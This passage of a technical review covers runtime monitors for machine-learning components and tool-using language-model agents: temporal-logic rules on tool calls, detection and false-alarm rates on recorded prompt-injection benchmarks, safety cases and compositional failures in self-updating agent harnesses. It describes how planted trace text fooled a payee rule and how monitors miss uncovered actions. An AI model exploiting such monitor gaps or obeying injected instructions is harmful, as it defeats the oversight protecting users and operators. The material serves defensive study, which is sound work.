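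The rules use temporal logic for finite traces, which suits agents because their sessions end. Suppose that each refund must be followed by a confirmation to the customer:

G (refund → F confirmation)

After a refund without a confirmation, ContrAgent's verdict is "active" because the confirmation may still come. If the session ends without one, the verdict becomes "fail". The monitor cannot block this violation because no single call causes it, but it returns a definite verdict, unlike a monitor for infinite traces.

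ContrAgent turns each contract into a state machine like the one for the Java iterator, so it checks each call with one table lookup, whereas Agent-C calls a solver. To apply the refund rule, it can store the account from the identity check and test whether the refund is for the same account. It can use the same state machine to block calls during a session or to grade a recorded session. Xiao and colleagues report results on four benchmarks that are competitive with those of language-model judges and other safeguards, with checks that run orders of magnitude faster. They also write that Agent-C relies on control over the model's tokens, but Agent-C's second version works without it.

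### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

These experiments use rules written for one shop or airline. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well general rules work. It replays recorded agent runs from public security benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. Five rules each require earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device.

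| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC (chains of calls that look harmless one by one) | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge (mixed records) | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo row includes only successful attacks, all against GPT-4o. In about half of these 1,931 attacks, a rule flagged a call before the final harmful one, which would have left time to intervene.

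A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for automatic blocking. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2.4% of the flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues recommend these general rules only for choosing runs for a person to review.

The main cause is that an AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, after which the agent works alone, so nobody can approve anything. "Approved" is therefore false at every step, and the formula flags every risky action, just as a list of forbidden words would. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user did give permission before the agent changed any data, but those recordings don't include labelled attacks. None of the benchmarks records clock times, so a rule such as "approval within the last 24 hours" cannot be tested on them.

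A rule that uses more of the trace does better. Take two runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The tools and their order are the same, and only the origin of the number differs. Kekatos and colleagues express this as

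G ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known(p) )

where "known" means that payee p has appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule about payments, this lowered false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs for GPT-4o. Across the recordings of all models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs.

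The rule depends on a trace that attackers can partly write. In the first version, text planted in the trace could make a stranger's account count as known, which defeated the check in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. The second version accepts an account number only from the result of a lookup that the agent requested. It resisted every variant of this attack tested, with no loss of detection. The two versions give identical verdicts on ordinary runs, so a test without an attacker would not reveal the difference.

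### Statements that another model has to judge

Many policies concern what a message means, which a program cannot read off a tool's name and arguments. A company might require that

G ∀m ( send_outside(m) and confidential(m) → ◆ approved(m) )

so that no message m with confidential data leaves without approval. The monitor can evaluate "send outside" exactly. "Confidential" needs a judgement about free text, usually by another language model, and so the missing ground truth returns. The formula is still exact, but one of its inputs is a guess.

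Suppose an agent sends 2,000 unapproved messages, 50 of them confidential, and the judging model misses 10% of the confidential ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The monitor then raises 45 correct alarms and 39 false ones, and misses 5 confidential messages. Almost half of the alarms are false, even though the monitor's logic is correct. If the errors are independent, a session with 30 unapproved messages, none of them confidential, has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

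ContrAgent avoids the problem by using only statements that a program can test without a model, such as whether a text matches a pattern, how often the agent has called a tool, or whether an amount is below a limit. Two checks of the same message then always give the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, a pattern can find a card number written in digits but will miss one spelled out in words.

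Approval can involve a judgement of this kind. τ-bench had no event for a customer's consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records it. The rule "no change without consent" checks whether the agent called this tool. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, it can record consent the customer never gave, and the run still satisfies the rule.

Another approach is to let the monitor return uncertain verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) divides each policy into rules about space, time and text, with a separate monitor for each. The possible verdicts are true, presumably true, presumably false and false. A component whose output is only a guess cannot produce a definite refusal on its own.

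Their main example is an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. A flight under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

1. It requests the marking, and the time monitor records that the flight now has it.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and only the free-text description mentions ammunition.
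4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

The system has to combine the marking, the position and the description to refuse the fourth call, because no call is forbidden by itself. It first tests each call on a copy of its mission model, so a refused call changes nothing.

The space monitor works on a graph that contains both terrain and computer systems. It measures distances on the terrain along paths that a threat could use. If landing zones must be at least 4 km from any threat, a zone 3 km away in the open breaks the rule, but one 2.5 km away behind a hill is acceptable because the threat would have to travel at least 4 km to reach it. For computer systems, the monitor counts how many boundaries between organisations a record would cross. It therefore treats opening a data channel to an unauthorised partner as a violation, even before any medical record is sent.

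In simulations of two military settings and one civil setting, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms. Each monitor alone, and each pair, let a substantial share through. After about four in five refusals, the agent still reached a permitted outcome. But in the flight example, the request is refused only if the text monitor recognises ammunition in the description, because the other two monitors would not flag it.

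### From a written policy to a formula

Someone has to translate the company's policy into formulas, and language models can help. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy document and had it write the Agent-C rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks, but when tested with a small Qwen model, both they and the hand-written rules gave 100% conformance and 42.1% task success. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one policy.

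An older test, cited by Dantas and colleagues, had much worse results. GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language, and 96.1% of its translations were valid in form but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The test covered planning problems rather than safety rules, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The gap between form and meaning still matters because a monitor accepts any valid formula, and if the formula is wrong, the monitor will still report full conformance when the agent satisfies it.

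People also leave gaps when they turn a policy into formulas. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula printed by Kamath and colleagues accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would pass unless the refund tool checks this itself. The policy also lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the printed identity formula covers only email, so it would turn away some legitimate customers. It also accepts anyone who knows a customer's email address.

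### What a conforming agent can still get wrong

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 56% of the airline tasks even though it obeyed every rule. An agent can follow the rules and still refund the right customer for the wrong item, book the wrong flight, or give a false answer without calling a tool. Temporal rules can restrict the content of a call or answer only where a program can compare it with a known value, such as the price in the order record. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC attacks cause harm through the meaning of text, which their rules cannot assess. The low detection rate on R-Judge has the same cause, since many of its unsafe records involve bad advice or private information in a reply.

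A monitor also cannot flag an action that no rule covers. All 136 STAC attacks that MonPoly missed ended in such an action, such as changing a spam filter, moving a calendar entry or adding a line to an existing document. An engineer can write a rule for each of these actions once someone has thought of it. The alternative is to forbid every call that no rule explicitly permits, but this would also block harmless calls that nobody anticipated.

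## From single monitors to a claim about the whole system

When a refund monitor raises no alarm, the agent has broken none of the rules the monitor checks. A claim that the shop's whole system is safe enough depends on how often the agent fails, how many of those failures the monitor misses, and what happens after an alarm. Engineers usually present that claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

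### Monitoring in practice

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who develop machine learning for critical systems. Eight worked at five companies, including a car manufacturer and a maker of telecommunications networks. The other two were university researchers with industry experience. The interviews yielded 17 challenges in six groups, and 12 of them, in five groups, concern run-time monitors:

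| Group | Challenges for monitors |
|---|---|
| Explaining the model | no access to its inner states; no account of how it fails; suppliers' trade secrets |
| Conditions for checks | unclear metrics and limits; unclear meaning of a model's confidence |
| Choice of data | no measure of variety |
| Cost of monitoring | limited computing power; deadlines; fewer correct detections |
| Safety standards | focus on process; no guidance on probabilistic software; safety cases that rest on the monitor alone |

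Heyn and colleagues link the sixth group, unclear operating conditions, only to training data, but an ODD monitor's limits also come from those conditions.

Some of these challenges make it hard to put a number on safety. One interviewee explained that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but regulates the development process for software instead. Four interviewees could treat the model only as a black box, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details. An engineer who doesn't know how a model fails can hardly predict which failures a monitor will catch. Another interviewee complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and wanted safety to come from both.

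*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic studies and 36 items of grey literature, such as company blogs, tool documentation and preprints. Gradual decline in a model's performance was the most common reason given for monitoring in the grey literature (28%, compared with 13% in academic work). Safety violations were a more common reason in academic work (17%, compared with 8% in the grey literature).

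By a count from the review's table of goals, 45 of the 136 studies aimed to detect falling performance and 27 to keep a system safe and reliable. Only two aimed to evaluate monitoring methods. The review excluded all work on language models and papers that only present a new detection method, so it understates how much testing researchers do. But the low number suggests that work on monitoring whole systems rarely measures how many failures the monitors miss, and a safety case needs that figure.

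### What the European aviation regulator asks for

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published its guidance on machine learning as a concept paper. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them (Level 2). According to *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), the guidance requires applicants to define the ODD rigorously and verify it. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) reduce the certification guidance on operation to two duties: the system must monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution.

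The runway detector's ODD monitor and image monitor perform roughly these two tasks, but their test did not show that either does better than random rejection. An applicant could therefore monitor conditions and inputs and still have no evidence of a low failure rate. That evidence has to come from a safety assessment of the component and its monitors together. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, accordingly treats out-of-distribution inputs as part of the safety assessment.

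The latest version of the concept paper is Proposed Issue 03, a draft that EASA opened for ten weeks of comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, the most autonomous in EASA's scheme. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, Bailey reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules of each area of aviation.

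### One failure in 100 and one miss in 10

Suppose a component fails on 1 input in 100 and its monitor misses 1 failure in 10. The share of inputs with an undetected failure is

P(failure and no alarm) = P(failure) × P(no alarm | failure) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. This calculation is exact and doesn't assume that the component and the monitor fail independently. The second factor already takes any connection into account, because it is the miss rate on the failures that this component actually has in use.

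Measuring that rate precisely takes many labelled inputs. Among 10,000 labelled inputs, the component would fail about 100 times. If the monitor missed 10 of these failures, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 4.9% to 17.6%, so the true product could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. A more reliable component would require even more inputs. If it failed once in 10,000 inputs, an engineer would need about a million labelled inputs to collect 100 failures.

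It is therefore tempting to test the monitor on failures that are easier to obtain, such as those on images of unknown objects, as Wu and colleagues did when they tested a digit classifier's monitor with pictures of clothing. The following invented numbers show how such a test can mislead:

| Failures on | Monitor misses | Share of failures in the test | Share of failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
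| unfamiliar inputs | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| ordinary-looking inputs | 55% | 10% | 80% |
| **all inputs** | | **10% missed** | **45% missed** |

The monitor detects each kind of failure at the same rate in both columns. But in use it misses 45% of all failures, so 4.5 inputs in 1,000 lead to an undetected failure instead of 1.

The multiplication can also go wrong when the monitor is a second network. Suppose both networks predict whether there is a car ahead, and the monitor raises an alarm when they disagree. The first network is wrong on 1% of all inputs and the second on 10%. Multiplying these rates again gives 1 in 1,000, but here the calculation does assume independence, because 10% is the second network's error rate on all inputs rather than on those where the first is wrong.

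If both networks learned from the same images, and those images contained no snow-covered cars, both may miss every such car. If they do, and these cars appear in 0.5% of inputs while the networks' other errors are independent, both networks are wrong on 0.5% + 0.05% = 0.55% of inputs. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.15, but undetected failures are more than five times as common as they would be if all errors were independent. In the worst case, the second network repeats every error of the first, and the monitor catches none of them.

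Difficult conditions can have the same effect on networks with separate training data. Suppose 10% of inputs come from fog. The first network is wrong on 0.5% of clear inputs and 5.5% of foggy ones, and the second on 5% and 55%. Their overall error rates are still 1% and 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both are wrong on

0.9 × 0.005 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.55 = 0.00325

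or about 3.3 inputs in 1,000, almost all of them in fog.

Errors do not always overlap this much. Together, the three runway monitors caught almost as many errors as independent monitors would have. But engineers have to measure the overlap because they cannot calculate it from the separate rates.

A failure rate per input also doesn't give the rate of accidents. A camera that takes 25 images per second delivers 90,000 per hour, so one undetected failure in 1,000 images means 90 failures per hour. A failure on a single image may do no harm if the next image is handled correctly, but failures on 90 images in a row could mean the car missed the same pedestrian for 3.6 seconds. The safety case therefore needs the frequency of such runs of failures.

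### Failure rates for each situation

Separate rates for clear weather and fog would have shown where the two networks fail together. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it with data from operation. An engineer first divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain at night. Each component then gets a contract. Its assumptions are the probabilities of the situations, and its guarantees are estimates of how reliably the component works in each one.

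The estimates use subjective logic, a form of probability that records separately how much evidence is missing. After r successes and s failures in a situation,

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

and the three add up to 1. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, if the engineer has no reason to expect success more than failure. With no data at all, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50%.

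Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector on 10,000 road images from BDD100K, a public driving collection. They counted each person in the images as a success if the detector found them and as a failure if it didn't:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65.0% |
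| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 25.0% |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the belief is 5/24 and the uncertainty 2/24, so the estimate is 5/24 + 1/24 = 25%. The overall figure of 65.3% barely reflects this weakness because fog is so rare in the collection. Herd and colleagues count fog among the conditions where the detector seems adequate but needs more testing. But 25% is far from adequate, and even 22 cases are enough to put the true share below about 45% if they are independent. They may not be, since several people can appear in one image.

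The system's current situation may be uncertain, so the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. Suppose the detector misses another person, and the weather sensors give an 80% probability of fog at dawn and a 20% probability of rain at night. The method adds 0.8 failures to the foggy situation and 0.2 to the rainy one. The estimate for fog falls from 25.0% to 24.2%, and the estimate for rain falls from 58.09% to 58.06%.

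Finally, the method combines the estimates into one figure for the component, weighting each estimate by how often its situation occurs. For the road images the result is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images, but the uncertainty is 21 times higher than in the pooled calculation. The separate estimates become more useful when conditions change. If 10% of the people a vehicle met were in fog at dawn or dusk, and it found 65.3% of the others, it would find 61.3% overall.

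Small errors in identifying the weather can distort the estimate for a rare situation. Herd and colleagues moved part of the clear-day data into the foggy situation and found that even small amounts had a visible effect. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day data would raise the estimate for fog from 25% to 51% and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. Their conclusion that such errors do not lead to overconfidence is therefore too optimistic. The same would happen without any outright mistake if the sensors gave fog a 1% probability on every clear day.

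Other limits concern the data. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. Old observations count as much as new ones, even if the detector's performance has changed. The counts also require knowing whether each output was right. Human labels provided this for the road images, but a vehicle in operation normally has no ground truth. Finally, a missed person counts the same whether they are distant and half-hidden or directly in front of the car, so a 35% miss rate is not the probability of a dangerous miss.

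Herd and colleagues want to avoid a single statistical model of the whole system because they consider it impractical to build and maintain. In their design, the perception component's guarantee can serve as evidence for an assumption in the planner's contract, and each contract can rest on a different kind of argument. They tested only one component and leave chaining components and adding run-time monitors to future work. An engineer could already treat a component and its monitor as one unit and count undetected failures in each situation. The count would include failures caused by weaknesses the two share, but undetected failures are rare, so most situations would need much more data.

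### Agent updates that fail in combination

If a danger arises only when components are combined, contracts for the separate components cannot support a claim about the whole system. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found such cases in language-model agents that update themselves (*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, 2026). An agent's harness is the software around the model that determines what the model can read, remember and do. It includes memory, prompts, reusable instructions and tools, and some agents revise all of these from experience.

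In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to the group that may access the bank accounts in the agent's memory, and another adds an account to that memory. Together, the updates let Bob access an account that he should not. Neither update does this alone, because without the second there is no account in memory to access, and without the first Bob has no permission.

The experiments used the open model Qwen3-32B and updates from existing self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and still let the agent do its task. The last column gives the failures that remained when they added their own monitor:

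| Benchmark | Pairs safe one by one | Unsafe together | Unsafe with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |

The rates depend heavily on how the benchmark pairs tasks and updates, so they do not predict how often a deployed agent would fail. But the 43 failures show that testing each update separately is not enough. Testing every pair isn't enough either, because in another 18 cases three updates were unsafe together although each update and each pair was safe.

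Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical. If the memory, the prompts and the tools each have n entries that could interact, there are 3n² + n³ ways to combine one entry from each of two or all three of them. That is 1,300 combinations for n = 10 and about a million for n = 100.

The monitor by Zhang and colleagues keeps a graph of combinations of entries that have occurred or seem plausible, and extends it only around the entries that an update changes. A small language model filters out implausible combinations. When all the entries in a combination become active during a task, the monitor checks the resulting action before the agent carries it out. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

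Zhang and colleagues report that at most 1.27% of all pairs still failed, but most pairs were never dangerous. The monitor missed 3 of the 43 actual failures, or 7%. It can catch only combinations in its graph, so a plausible-looking filter error leaves failures it cannot detect.

A rule about the action itself, such as "Bob may not read this account", would catch the violation whatever combination of updates caused it. The temporal rules on tool calls have this advantage if someone has written the rule.

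### Verifying the monitor

A monitor may also raise no alarm because it has a fault or has stopped running. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the monitor works, and the kind of evidence depends on the monitor's design. The iterator monitor and the runway detector's ODD monitor are simple enough for an engineer to check by hand, and the command logic for the taxiing aircraft has a proof of correctness.

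Such a proof establishes only that the program implements its formula. A perfect implementation of the faulty overlap rule for object detectors would still miss jumps. Engineers can find mistakes in the formula by running the monitor on short traces whose correct verdict they already know. A trace with two objects, one of which jumps, is enough to reveal the flaw in the overlap rule.

When a monitor is itself learned, or its thresholds come from data, there is usually no complete formula to prove, so the evidence has to be a measured miss rate. Deliberate faults, such as the tape over the drone's lens, help test whether the monitor reacts at all, but the resulting miss rate applies only to those faults. Retraining the component can also change the miss rate of an unchanged monitor, because the retrained component fails on different inputs.

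The monitor must also run on the system's hardware. One person interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said that a car has little computing power to spare and that the monitor may need a separate device. Another described the protection a safety-critical monitor needs when it shares a computer with a model that is not certified to the same level. Without protected memory and communication, the same fault that makes the model fail could disable the monitor. A monitor also misses a failure if its verdict arrives too late to act on, and a test on recorded data will not count these misses unless it measures how long the monitor takes.

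### Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the response works, and an unnecessary response can cause harm of its own. Suppose the component from the first calculation produces 100,000 outputs, and every failure without an effective response causes harm. The monitor also rejects 5% of the correct outputs. The response fails to prevent harm after 1 correct alarm in 20, and causes harm after 1 false alarm in 100. The total is then:

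| Cause of harm | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure missed | 1,000 × 0.1 | 100 |
| Failure caught, response ineffective | 900 × 0.05 | 45 |
| False alarm, response harmful | 99,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 | about 50 |

The result is about 195 cases, nearly twice the 100 expected from multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate. A stricter threshold would reduce the first number but increase the third, so an engineer cannot choose the threshold without knowing how the system responds to an alarm.

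The right response to an alarm also depends on the situation. An aircraft taxiing slowly can usually stop, but the crew of one about to touch down may need to abort the landing. A car can brake gently after a doubtful alarm and hard after a clear one. Waiting also leaves less time to act, and the Uber test vehicle's one-second delay used up most of the time it had left. An alarm about a single wrong output may require only that the system discard it, whereas repeated alarms in fog are a reason to exclude fog from the ODD until the component has improved.

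If the response is to alert a person, the number of false alarms matters even when each one is harmless. In the calculation above, the monitor raises 4,950 false alarms and 900 correct ones, so the operator gets five or six false alarms for every correct one. Naveed and colleagues found that only one of 136 studies aimed to prevent alert fatigue, the tendency to stop reacting to alarms that are usually false. If the operator came to ignore a third of all alarms, 300 of the 900 detected failures would get no response, raising the total number of unanswered failures from 100 to 400.
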